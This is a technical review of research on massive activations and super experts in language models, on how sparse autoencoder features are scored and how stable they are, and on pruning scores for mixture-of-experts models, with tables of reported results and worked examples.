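Training the super weights reduced both models to chance performance, while training random weights improved them. More than a third of the trained super weights changed by over 10%. Subramanian and colleagues argue that a super weight works only in combination with the weights around it, so changing it alone disrupts how they work together. The low-rank method, LoRA, has few adjustable numbers but changes every weight in a matrix in a coordinated way.

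The random-weight result comes from one training run. All the methods used the same learning rate, and smaller steps might have done less harm to such sensitive weights. It is also unclear which weights the experiment trained, because one passage describes them as the largest weights and another as the ones on Yu's list. That list has only two weights for OLMo-1B, so most of the 4,096 must have come from elsewhere.

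### Super experts

Many recent models replace the feed-forward block with a mixture of experts, a set of parallel sub-networks from which a router picks a few for each token. In these models, a few whole experts can be the source of massive activations. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, look for such experts by recording the largest output each expert produces. An expert counts as a super expert if its largest output is in the top 0.5% across all experts and at least a tenth of the overall maximum, and if it is in a layer where massive activations form.

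Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has three super experts out of 6,144. Their largest outputs were 744, 540 and 430, while the next expert reached 63.5. DeepSeek-R1 has ten out of 15,677. The same experts stood out on text, mathematics and code, and training after the initial phase did not change which ones they were.

Su and colleagues then made the models skip these experts whenever the router chose them. As a control, they made the models skip the same number of other experts, chosen at random.

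| Model and test | Original | Without super experts | Without random experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, perplexity | 8.70 | 59.86 | 8.71 |
| Qwen3, school mathematics, reasoning mode off | 89.6% | 42.4% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3, MATH-500, reasoning mode on | 88.0% | 1.4% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, perplexity | 3.33 | 5.18 | 3.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MATH-500 | 97.6% | 4.0% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 79.3% | 0% | 77.7% |

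MATH-500 and AIME consist of competition problems. Skipping random experts from the same layers as the super experts was just as harmless, so layer position does not explain the difference.

In DeepSeek-R1, perplexity rose by little more than half, but the model lost almost all its ability to solve problems. Perplexity can understate such damage because the model predicts each token after genuine text, whereas a solution to a competition problem runs to thousands of tokens that the model generates itself. One-step error in a weather emulator has the same weakness. Without its super experts, Qwen3 repeated itself on nearly every MATH-500 problem until it reached the length limit. In OLMo-7B, by contrast, the damage was visible in perplexity but not in accuracy.

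The likely cause is the chain described above. The router gives the super experts exceptionally high scores for the first token, and removing these experts makes the massive activations disappear. In Qwen3, attention to the first token then fell by about 90% or more in most layers. An expert can thus be indispensable because of its effect on one token per text, and criteria for pruning ordinary experts may overlook that effect. If the experts matter only because they produce the massive activation, writing its mean value into the hidden state in their place should largely restore the model.

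### Artefact or function

A trained model can depend on something that a differently trained model would not need. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) reports this for earlier language models, in which a few outlier dimensions played a part similar to that of massive activations. Removing two of these dimensions from BERT after it had trained on a specific task lowered its score by up to 44 points, but removing them before that training lowered it by at most 2.9 points, because the network could adapt. A model's collapse after its massive activations are deleted is therefore weak evidence that language modelling requires them.

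Several experiments suggest that a language model doesn't have to develop massive activations. When Sun and colleagues retrained GPT-2 with extra learned constants in its attention blocks, it no longer developed them. Owen and colleagues found that this method didn't work in some other cases. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that changing the normalisation suppresses massive activations but preserves attention sinks, and that either can be suppressed without making language modelling worse. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a design that cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, while the first token still received about 30% of attention. Sinks are harder to remove. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) added a learned sink to a model, but the first token still acted as a sink in several heads (parallel units of attention).

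Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues the opposite. He reasoned that a model might create massive activations because its hidden state has to hold both intermediate work and the answer, so he built small models with a separate, protected channel for the answer. The table's first measure compares the largest dimension with the median one, and the second compares the largest dimension's size on the first token with its average size.

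| Design, 290 million weights | Largest dimension relative to median | Concentration on first token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Extra normalisation in attention | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Protected channel | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected channel, pressed to store less | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The outlier reappeared in the protected channel, smaller but more concentrated on the first token. All four designs predicted text about equally well, including the one whose extra normalisation removed the concentration on the first token. Vemula takes the outlier's reappearance as evidence that the model relies on it, but his results show only that training readily produces such outliers. He trained each design only once, and the outlier in his standard model was not concentrated on the first token.

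Massive activations may instead be useful during training. Every later token can attend to the first one, so training signals (gradients) from all of them accumulate there. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that massive activations limit these gradients, because normalisation divides a token's gradient by the token's overall size. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, removed large channels one at a time and found that the gradient did vary in inverse proportion to overall size. The largest channel was not special, and removing it changed the token's size by only about 5%. Chance also largely determines which channels become massive, since three training runs of one model with different random seeds had none of their top three channels in common. A role in training cannot explain why deletion breaks a finished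 model, which no longer receives gradients.

Massive activations may also help a model resist small, deliberately harmful changes in the input. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that they move a token's representation away from points where the network's response changes abruptly. As language models trained, their massive activations and this resistance grew closely together. If massive activations cause the resistance, models trained without them should be easier to attack, even when their perplexity is just as good.

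## Explained variance and causal effect of sparse autoencoder features

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes its activation hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to split activations into features that are easier to understand. Training rewards an SAE for explaining variance in the activations, but people who study the features usually want to know how the model uses them.

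### How SAEs work and how researchers score them

An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model and computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes a strength for every feature, and TopK keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero. Each column of the decoder $D$ is the direction of one feature, and the SAE reconstructs the activation by adding up the directions of the active features, weighted by their strengths. Training minimises the average squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. An older design has no fixed $k$ and instead adds a penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$ on the total strength of the features.

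Besides explained variance, researchers report loss recovered, which measures how well the model works with $\hat{x}$. They insert the reconstruction in place of the activation, run the rest of the model and compute

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L_{\text{removed}}$ is the loss after replacing the whole activation with zeros or with its mean. On Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE trained by Delisle and Tan raised the loss from 2.51 to 2.63, which is a 12% rise in perplexity. If removal raised the loss to 5, the SAE would recover 95.4% of it, and if removal raised it to 10, the same SAE would recover 98.5%. Zeros also delete the massive activations that many models need, so they tend to give a high $L_{\text{removed}}$ and a flattering score. Delisle and Tan avoid the problem by reporting the rise in loss itself.

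Researchers score a single feature by either ablating it or steering with it (forcing its activation to a chosen value). Unlike zero ablation, steering can have an effect on inputs where the feature is inactive.

### Easy and hard features

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute an easy feature and a hard one from lists of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and their last hidden layer served the same function for each, as the input to a yes-or-no classifier. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for only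 about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters for the easy feature and hardly any trace of the hard one.

Deleting all information about the hard feature from this layer would reduce explained variance, as measured by regression, by about 5 percentage points, but accuracy on the hard task would fall from 100% to 50%, which is chance. Deleting the easy feature would lower accuracy on the easy task by the same amount, but would reduce explained variance by ten times as much.

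Part of the gap arose because the networks learned the easy feature almost at once, and its variance kept growing while they learned the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Networks can also compute whether a sum is odd in several ways, and the intermediate results spread over many directions that are not included in the 5%. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. They found similar biases in larger architectures, as well as biases towards features that were common in the training data, although some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task reversed the bias.

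Any method that ranks features by variance is biased towards the easy feature. Principal component analysis, for example, finds it first. The bias also affects comparisons between networks. A network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task, and very different from one trained only on the hard task. An SAE minimises squared error, so when it can use only a few features at a time, representing the easy feature reduces the error much more than representing the hard one. A feature's low share of variance is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use it.

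### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

Massive activations produce a much larger distortion. In the Qwen-2.5-7B example from the first section, one direction holds 99.888% of the variance, and Delisle and Tan's SAEs reconstruct it almost perfectly but leave 33.0% of the rest unexplained. Their total unexplained variance is therefore

$$0.99888 \times 0 + 0.00112 \times 0.330 \approx 0.00037,$$

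or 0.037%, which gives the reported 99.96% explained. The total makes the error outside the dominant direction look about 890 times smaller than it is.

| Model | Variance in the dominant direction | Total left unexplained | Left unexplained outside that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
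| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% |

The Qwen SAEs explain the largest share of total variance in the table and the Gemma SAEs the smallest, but the Qwen SAEs explain the smallest share of the variance outside the dominant direction.

Massive activations can dominate the variance even though they are nearly constant where they occur, because they occur on few tokens. Suppose the largest one in LLaMA2-7B, which has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, occurred on 1% of tokens and the value were zero elsewhere. The difference between the two groups of tokens would contribute $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 2557^2 \approx 64{,}700$ to the variance, while variation within the 1% would contribute only $0.01 \times 141^2 \approx 200$. Almost all the variance would therefore come from whether a token has a massive activation rather than from differences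 in size among those activations.

About 1.4% of tokens in GPT-2 and 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B had unusually large activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, these tokens were mostly at the first position, and excluding that position lowered the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen, the share stayed at 99.7% after the same exclusion, so dropping the first token does not work for every model.

Some published SAEs have the same problem. For Qwen Scope, a public collection, the error outside the dominant direction was typically about 99 times the total error. When Delisle and Tan left out the 0.8% of tokens with extreme activations, which the collection's developers had also excluded from training, the ratio fell to about 1.03. Other collections rescale each token's activation first, which largely removes the distortion.

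### Important features that do not recur

Delisle and Tan also trained each SAE several times from different random starting points. They counted a feature as shared if another run had a feature pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In the models with a strongly dominant direction, the features with the largest ablation effects recurred least reliably, although one would expect them to recur most reliably.

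There are many ways to build the dominant direction out of features, which explains the instability. Let $v$ be that direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it. An SAE can use one feature along $v$, or it can use the pair

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u.$$

Activating both features equally cancels the $u$ parts and leaves $v$. TopK limits only the number of active features, so training doesn't favor the single feature if the SAE can activate both. Each training run can learn a different $u$.

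These pairs also produce misleading ablation scores. If the activation is $a$ times $v$, removing both features leaves a squared error of $a^2$, but removing only one leaves $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$, which is $8.3a^2$ at an angle of 80 degrees. The feature looks important because removing it disrupts a cancellation that the SAE created. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the part of each top feature perpendicular to $v$. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this raised the loss by 88–100% as much as removing the whole feature did, even though the reconstruction along $v$ was unchanged.

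To fix this, they subtract the dominant direction from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the direction back before passing the reconstruction to the model.

| Model | All features that recur | Top 50 that recur, ordinary SAE | Top 50 that recur, with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
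| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% |

On Qwen, the fix also cut the error outside the dominant direction by 34% and the rise in the model's loss by 44%. The other models improved much less. For an existing SAE, it is enough to exclude from the ranking any feature that points even slightly along the dominant direction. This removes at most 4% of the features and makes the top 50 about as stable. A penalty on total activation strength also works, because a pair of features at 80 degrees to $v$ needs nearly six times the total strength of a single feature along $v$. On GPT-2, such a penalty raised the share of recurring top features from 6% to 95% and barely changed the reconstruction.

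The choice of replacement value also matters. When Delisle and Tan replaced GPT-2 features on every token with random values from each feature's own distribution, only 4% of the top 50 recurred, compared with 83% when they replaced values only where a feature was active. The second procedure comes closer to measuring a conditional effect. In Pythia-1.4B, it raised the share only to 27.5%.

To test whether the filtered rankings were more useful, they edited five of the top 50 features to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, features from the ordinary ranking never succeeded, while features from the filtered ranking succeeded in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases. This was despite the filtered features in GPT-2 having an average ablation effect about a seventh as large as that of the ordinary ones. In Gemma-2-2B, where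 the ranking was already stable, every version of the ranking succeeded about 64% of the time. Filtering made almost no difference to how well simple classifiers could use the features to recognise topics and sentiment. The SAEs also remained unstable overall, with roughly a third to a half of all features still failing to recur.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Some interpretability researchers argue that the problem goes beyond one dominant direction. They say that decomposing a layer's activations in isolation finds patterns that describe those activations well, but that the model's later layers may not use.

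In one of their examples, ten units together compute $x^2$. Each unit outputs a different bent line, and the next layer adds the ten values with fixed weights $w$. Only this sum affects later layers. The activations can also vary along nine other directions, but that variation is a by-product of the calculation. An SAE trained only on the activations gets no information about $w$, so its training doesn't particularly favor finding the direction of $w$. The gradient of the output with respect to the ten activations, however, equals $w$ on every input. In a real layer, thousands of such calculations may share the same units, which makes the relevant directions much harder to separate.

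In another example, a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE can describe each object with one feature, such as "blue square", or with two, such as "blue" and "square". Sparsity favours the single feature, even though the model uses two.

The researchers call this argument suggestive rather than conclusive, and note that sparsity sometimes favours the separate features. For example, if three features were active in each of two groups, describing every combination would take nine active features, while describing the groups separately would take six. Even then, the model might not use the sparser description. The researchers also doubt that existing methods that use several layers solve all their examples.

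Critics have replied that ablation and steering can show whether a model uses a feature. These tests can rule out a pattern that the model ignores, but they do not establish that the feature has the right boundaries, since steering with "blue square" also changes the output. Critics also argue that people need a translation into human concepts, so it is useful to know that a model represents red squares however it divides them up internally. The original researchers object that the raw units also contain all the information, yet nobody considers them an adequate explanation. Critics further reply that studying weights instead would not be enough, because weights alone do not reveal what a model's inputs mean, so any judgement about safety also needs activations on real data.

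The argument's importance depends on what the features are used for. A monitor that flags text about a topic may work with features the model never uses as separate quantities, if they track the topic reliably. But an engineer who wants to change the model's behaviour needs the features that affect later layers.

### Training on outputs and decomposing weights

End-to-end SAEs are one response. Instead of comparing $\hat{x}$ with $x$, their training loss compares the model's next-token probabilities $p$ before the reconstruction goes in with the probabilities $\hat{p}$ afterwards:

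$$L = D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat{p}) + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

For a small reconstruction error $e$, the first term is approximately $\tfrac12 e^{\top}Fe$, where the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in each direction. Ordinary training uses $e^{\top}e$, which weights all directions equally. In the $x^2$ example, end-to-end training does not penalize errors along the nine unused directions.

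An SAE trained only to match the model's output could produce the right probabilities by making later layers compute something different from what they normally compute. A common remedy is to also penalise differences in the later layers' activations, but this brings back some squared error and its bias.

Another response decomposes the weights directly. In a method called stochastic parameter decomposition, researchers write each weight matrix as a sum of simple components,

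$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

where each component reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes to another, $u_c$. A small auxiliary network then assigns each component a causal importance between 0 and 1 on each input. During training, the method multiplies every component by a random number between its importance and 1 and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. A component with an importance of 1 therefore stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 may keep any share of its strength. A penalty keeps the total importance low.

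Removing many components at random reveals redundancy that ablating them one at a time does not. If two components have the same effect, random scaling sometimes weakens both at once, which changes the output unless at least one has high importance.

The main difficulty is scale, since a model has far more weights than a layer has activations. The components also come without labels, so someone still has to examine the inputs on which each one matters. Researchers found related methods, which place a sparsity penalty on gradient-based estimates of importance, brittle and hard to train.

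### What happens when one feature changes

A feature's influence on the output may differ from one input to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed SAE features from Gemma-2-2B on up to 64 inputs each and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They tested whether the changes for each feature pointed in a consistent direction across inputs. They used three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features.

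One group of 239 features was active in tasks where the answer depended on the prompt, such as copying an arbitrary word, applying an invented rule or translating a word. Only three of these features had effects in a single consistent direction, and three more had effects confined to a few directions. Another 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 did not fit any category.

These features still had a large effect on accuracy. In a task where the model had to find certain words and output their label, removing nine features together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity lowered it to 93.6% on average.

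A feature that helps with copying would be expected to have inconsistent effects. Removing it lowers the score of "apple" when the word to copy is "apple" and the score of "car" when the word is "car". If the effects on 64 inputs were equally large and mutually perpendicular, their average would be only an eighth as long as each one. So an average effect vector would make an influential feature look weak, and steering with a fixed vector would not reproduce the feature's effects.

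The other group of features came from a task that involved identifying a city's country. Depending on the type of SAE, 14–36% of the features with enough data had effects confined to a few directions, but no more than 14 features in any SAE had a single consistent direction. The results come from one layer of one fairly small model, and many features didn't fit any category, so it is unclear how common each kind of effect is.

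A feature can also have no ablation effect and still work for steering. The evidence comes from *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), a small audit by one independent researcher, mostly of a toy network that compressed 32 known features into eight dimensions. The network dropped ten of the features and stored some of the others in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The SAE learned one feature for each pair, which was active for only one member because SAE activations cannot be negative.

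For the other member, the SAE feature never activated, so ablating it had exactly zero effect. But when Bal forced it to a negative value, the output for that member rose by 143 to 310 times the average change in the other outputs. A monitor based on this feature would miss the concept, although an engineer could use the feature to produce it. Bal found five such cases, but they involve only three distinct pairs in one toy network, and the negative values never occur when the SAE runs normally.

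Bal's headline figure, that up to 77% of recovered features are inert in a poor SAE, should be treated with caution because it counts the best match for each of 22 features in an early run, and most of those matches were too weak to pass the audit's test of recovery. In the later, more controlled run, 3 of the 18 features that passed this test in the poor SAE were inert, as were 2 of the 22 that passed in the good one. In a check on a published SAE for GPT-2-small, only 7 of 83 concepts passed an easier test. One of the seven was inert, but seven concepts are too few to estimate a rate.

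### Features too rare to learn

If an SAE lacks a feature that is active with strength $a$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens, its average squared error rises by about $p\,a^2$. A rare feature therefore gets little weight in this average, like the rare switch in the first section.

Rare features are at a disadvantage because the dictionary has a fixed number of entries and common features reduce the error more. The sparsity penalty does not cause this. The average penalty for using a feature is $p\lambda a$, so $p$ scales the penalty and the reduction in error equally, and rare features would still be worth learning if the dictionary had unlimited space.

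Suppose all concepts are equally strong and the $r$-th most common one has a frequency proportional to $1/r$, as is roughly true of words. A dictionary with $m$ features would then hold the $m$ most common concepts, and the rarest of these would have a frequency proportional to $1/m$. Including concepts half as common would therefore require a dictionary roughly twice as large.

Researchers at Anthropic reported a similar relation in 2024 for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A concept had about an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency was roughly one divided by the number of features in use, so finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion features in use. Their largest dictionary had 34 million features, of which only about 12 million were in use. The model could name every London borough, but the dictionary had features for only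 about 60% of them.

A larger dictionary also needs more data. Delisle and Tan trained on 5 million tokens, where a concept that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about five times. Their training drew 82 million samples from this set, so it would have repeated each example about 16 times without adding new ones. Rare features take longer to learn even when there is room for them. One of Bal's toy networks had enough room for every feature, but when inputs were rarely active, up to 82% of features still looked entangled after 1,500 training steps. All were separate after 8,000 steps.

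Researchers also tend to filter out the rarest features before measuring. Delisle and Tan's figures cover only features that fire on more than about 0.09% of tokens, which excludes nearly two thirds of the Qwen dictionary's features, including those that never fire. Hoang and colleagues required at least eight usable inputs per feature, and 40–59% of their city-and-country features had fewer. The stability and influence measurements above therefore provide little evidence about rare features.

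A model can use a concept even if the dictionary has no feature for it. The missing information ends up in the reconstruction error, or the SAE approximates it with more common features. Failing to find a feature for a rare dangerous ability is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks that ability. Oversampling relevant text would help, since making a concept 1,000 times as common in the SAE's training data multiplies its weight in the loss by the same factor. But this works only for concepts that researchers already suspect and can find examples of.

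## Pruning rarely used parts and the loss of rare abilities

Pruning deletes parts of the language model itself, whereas a sparse autoencoder that misses a rare concept leaves the model unchanged. Engineers prune mainly to save memory. *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3.5-122B-A10B as its main example. Experts hold 116 billion of this model's 122 billion parameters. Each token uses only eight experts per layer, but all 256 must be in memory. Deleting half of the experts would free about 115 GB.

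Engineers give each weight, neuron or expert a pruning score, which estimates how much its removal would harm the model. They then delete the parts with the lowest scores.

### From weight size to estimated loss

The simplest score is a weight's magnitude. It needs no data, but a small weight can matter a great deal if the loss is very sensitive to it. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, published in 1990, therefore estimated the rise in training loss directly. If the weights $u$ change by $\delta u$, the loss $E$ changes by

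$$\delta E = \sum_i g_i\,\delta u_i + \frac12\sum_i h_{ii}\,\delta u_i^2 + \frac12\sum_{i\neq j} h_{ij}\,\delta u_i\,\delta u_j + \dots,$$

where $g$ contains the first derivatives of the loss and $h$ the second derivatives. The first sum vanishes if training has converged. Le Cun and colleagues dropped the third by assuming that deletions do not interact, and the remaining terms by assuming that the loss is nearly quadratic. Deleting weight $k$ means changing it by $-u_k$, so its score is

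$$s_k = \frac{h_{kk}\,u_k^2}{2}.$$

For example, a weight of 1 with a second derivative of 0.02 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.1 with a second derivative of 10 scores 0.05. Pruning by magnitude would delete the smaller weight first, although removing it does five times as much harm.

On a network with 2,578 adjustable parameters that read handwritten digits, deleting parameters by this score did much less damage than deleting them by magnitude. The predicted loss was accurate for up to about 800 deletions, after which the neglected interactions became important. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) used all the second derivatives, including the interactions, and reported that both earlier methods often removed the wrong weights.

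Second derivatives take a lot of computation for a large language model, so a common alternative, used by the pruning method Wanda, is to score each weight by its magnitude times the typical size of its input. This score follows from the same reasoning, applied to one layer's output instead of the final loss. Removing a weight $w$ with input $x$ changes the output by $wx$, so the mean squared change is $w^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]$, and the score is proportional to the square root of that.

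All of these scores except magnitude are averages over data, usually a small calibration set run through the trained model. If an input has size $a$ on a fraction $p$ of tokens and is otherwise zero, the weight-times-input score is $|w|\,a\sqrt{p}$. A weight whose input is active on one token in 10,000 therefore scores a hundredth of what it would if the input were always active at that size.

### An expert used on one token in 10,000

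The simplest score for an expert is its frequency, the number of calibration tokens for which the router picks it. Expert Activation Norm (EAN) instead adds up the size of the expert's output over those tokens. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, proposed an average over only the tokens that use the expert:

$$\text{score of expert } j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{t\ \text{using}\ j} \|f_j(t)\|\; g_j(t).$$

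Here $n_j$ is the number of tokens $t$ for which the router picks expert $j$, $f_j$ is the expert's output and $g_j$ is the weight the router gives it. The score, called REAP, is a conditional effect.

Suppose a layer has 128 experts and the router picks eight per token, giving each a weight of 1/8. The average expert processes 625 of every 10,000 tokens. The table compares an average expert with three invented ones.

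| Expert | Size of output when used | Frequency score, per 10,000 tokens | EAN score, per 10,000 tokens | REAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 8 | 625 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Busy, weak output | 2 | 1,250 | 2,500 | 0.25 |
| Rare, strong output | 80 | 1 | 80 | 10 |
| Rare, weak output | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |

An engineer who had to delete two of the four experts would delete the two rare ones if ranking by frequency or EAN, and the two with weak outputs if ranking by REAP. The rare strong expert would need an output of size 5,000 to match the typical expert's EAN score.

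REAP does not account for which expert replaces a deleted one, because the replacement varies from token to token. If the router's next-best expert produces nearly the same output, the deletion does little harm. REAP also measures only the change in one layer's output, which later layers may not use.

A conditional average still has to be estimated from examples. For the smaller models, Lasby and colleagues calibrated on about 2.1 million tokens, which would include about 210 uses of an expert that the router picks once in 10,000 tokens. If the calibration text leaves out the expert's main subject, it may contain no uses of that expert, or only atypical ones with weak outputs.

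### Images that pruned networks classify differently

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) showed that pruning can damage performance on some images much more than others while barely changing average accuracy. They trained 30 image classifiers without pruning and 30 at each level of pruning, gradually deleting the smallest weights during training. They called a test image a pruning identified exemplar if the label chosen by most networks at a given pruning level differed from the label chosen by most unpruned networks. The table shows the results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

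| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes affected unusually strongly or weakly | Images whose majority label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 3.6% |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 4.4% |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 6.1% |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 10.3% |

The affected classes are those whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the overall accuracy did. On average, the losses among them were much larger than the gains.

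The figures for 30% pruning may be mostly due to chance. At the 5% significance level that Hooker and colleagues used, about 50 of 1,000 classes would count as affected even if pruning affected all classes equally. Storing the weights at half precision barely changed accuracy, but 58 classes still counted as affected and the majority label changed for 4.0% of images. At 90% pruning, the number of affected classes and the share of images with changed labels are both far higher.

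The unpruned networks also did poorly on the changed images, classifying about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged the given label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the changed images and 9% of the others. They also found that 44% of the changed images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. Some of the changes are therefore harmless, particularly since an image can count as changed even if its original label was wrong.

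### Frequency, REAP and HOPE

Lasby and colleagues compared the expert scores on current language models, calibrating mainly on programming data. The table shows average accuracy on two sets of programming tasks.

| Model | Experts removed | Unpruned | Frequency | EAN | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 25% | 55.8% | 55.3% | 55.4% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50% | 55.8% | 45.2% | 53.0% | 54.1% |
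| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 25% | 63.6% | 51.6% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50% | 63.6% | 1.0% | 58.0% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 25% | 63.1% | 28.4% | 57.9% | 64.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 50% | 63.1% | 5.6% | 48.7% | 62.4% |

Pruning the least frequently used experts destroyed the programming ability of the two largest models. EAN also favours experts that are used often but did far better, so much of the failure seems to come from ignoring the experts' outputs, not only from penalizing rarely used experts.

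The models pruned with REAP lost more on other tasks. When half its experts were removed, Qwen3-30B's average on multiple-choice questions fell from 72.1% to 50.3%. Calibrating on general web text raised multiple-choice scores only slightly. Kimi-K2's score on tasks that require several rounds of tool use fell from 35.5% to 16.4%.

REAP scores each expert as if the others were staying, which is the same simplification that Le Cun and colleagues made for weights. Tseng and colleagues' method, HOPE, adds the interactions between pairs. They define a matrix

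$$F_{ij} = \frac1N\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}_{ij}} g_i(x)\,g_j(x)\,\|f_i(x)\|\,\|f_j(x)\|,$$

where $N$ is the number of calibration tokens and $\mathcal{X}_{ij}$ the tokens that use both experts. They then look for the set of experts to delete that minimises $p^{\top}Fp$, where $p_i$ is 1 if expert $i$ goes and 0 if it stays.

Suppose that two experts each process 100 tokens and contribute an output of size 1 after weighting. If they never process the same token, deleting both produces a total squared error of $100 \times 1^2 + 100 \times 1^2 = 200$. If they always process the same tokens, the error is $100 \times (1+1)^2 = 400$. REAP gives the two experts the same scores in both cases.

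Tseng and colleagues prove that the minimum of this sum limits the error in the layer's output. Their proof does not cover the version they use in practice, which divides each entry by the number of tokens that use both experts, instead of by $N$, so that rare but strong pairs count.

The experiments compared five pruning scores on three models at pruning rates of 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 50%, with two calibration sets. The frequency score ranked last in 43 of 54 comparisons. At the highest rates, HOPE's average rank was 1.58 and REAP's was 2.42. On demanding software-engineering tasks, HOPE beat REAP at high rates by an average of 2.8 percentage points. In its worst comparison, HOPE trailed the leading method by 4.5 points.

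Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, also choose experts jointly, by how well the remaining ones reproduce the layer's original output. In one version, each token's error counts in proportion to

$$w(x) = \sum_{e\ \text{used on}\ x} \frac{1}{n_e},$$

where $n_e$ is the number of calibration tokens that use expert $e$. An expert with 10 tokens then has the same total weight as one with 100,000. The price is that the 10 tokens determine its influence almost alone, so an untypical sample can mislead the method.

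### Neurons inside experts

An expert may contain neurons that serve quite different subjects. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, scored individual neurons separately on text from several domains, including mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese. For neuron $i$ in expert $e$ and domain $d$, the score is

$$I = \Big(\sum_{t\in d}\big[p^e(t)\,a_i(t)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2}\|w_i\|,$$

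where $p^e$ is the router's weight for the expert, $a_i$ the neuron's activation and $w_i$ its outgoing weights. This is again weight times input, with the router's weight included.

When they selected the top 6.25% of neurons for each domain, two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of them, while samples from different domains shared only 15–24%. A domain's neurons were concentrated in certain experts, but these experts also held neurons for other domains. Deleting a whole expert can therefore damage several abilities, and keeping it for one domain also keeps many neurons that the domain does not need.

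Zhou and colleagues then pruned neurons instead of experts, balancing the scores so that each domain counted. With 75% of the neurons left, six models kept 91–98% of their performance on average. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the method beat REAP by 2.9 percentage points across eleven tasks. The balancing protects only the domains in the calibration data. Within a domain, the score still adds up squares over tokens, so a neuron for a rare topic in medicine is still more likely to be pruned.

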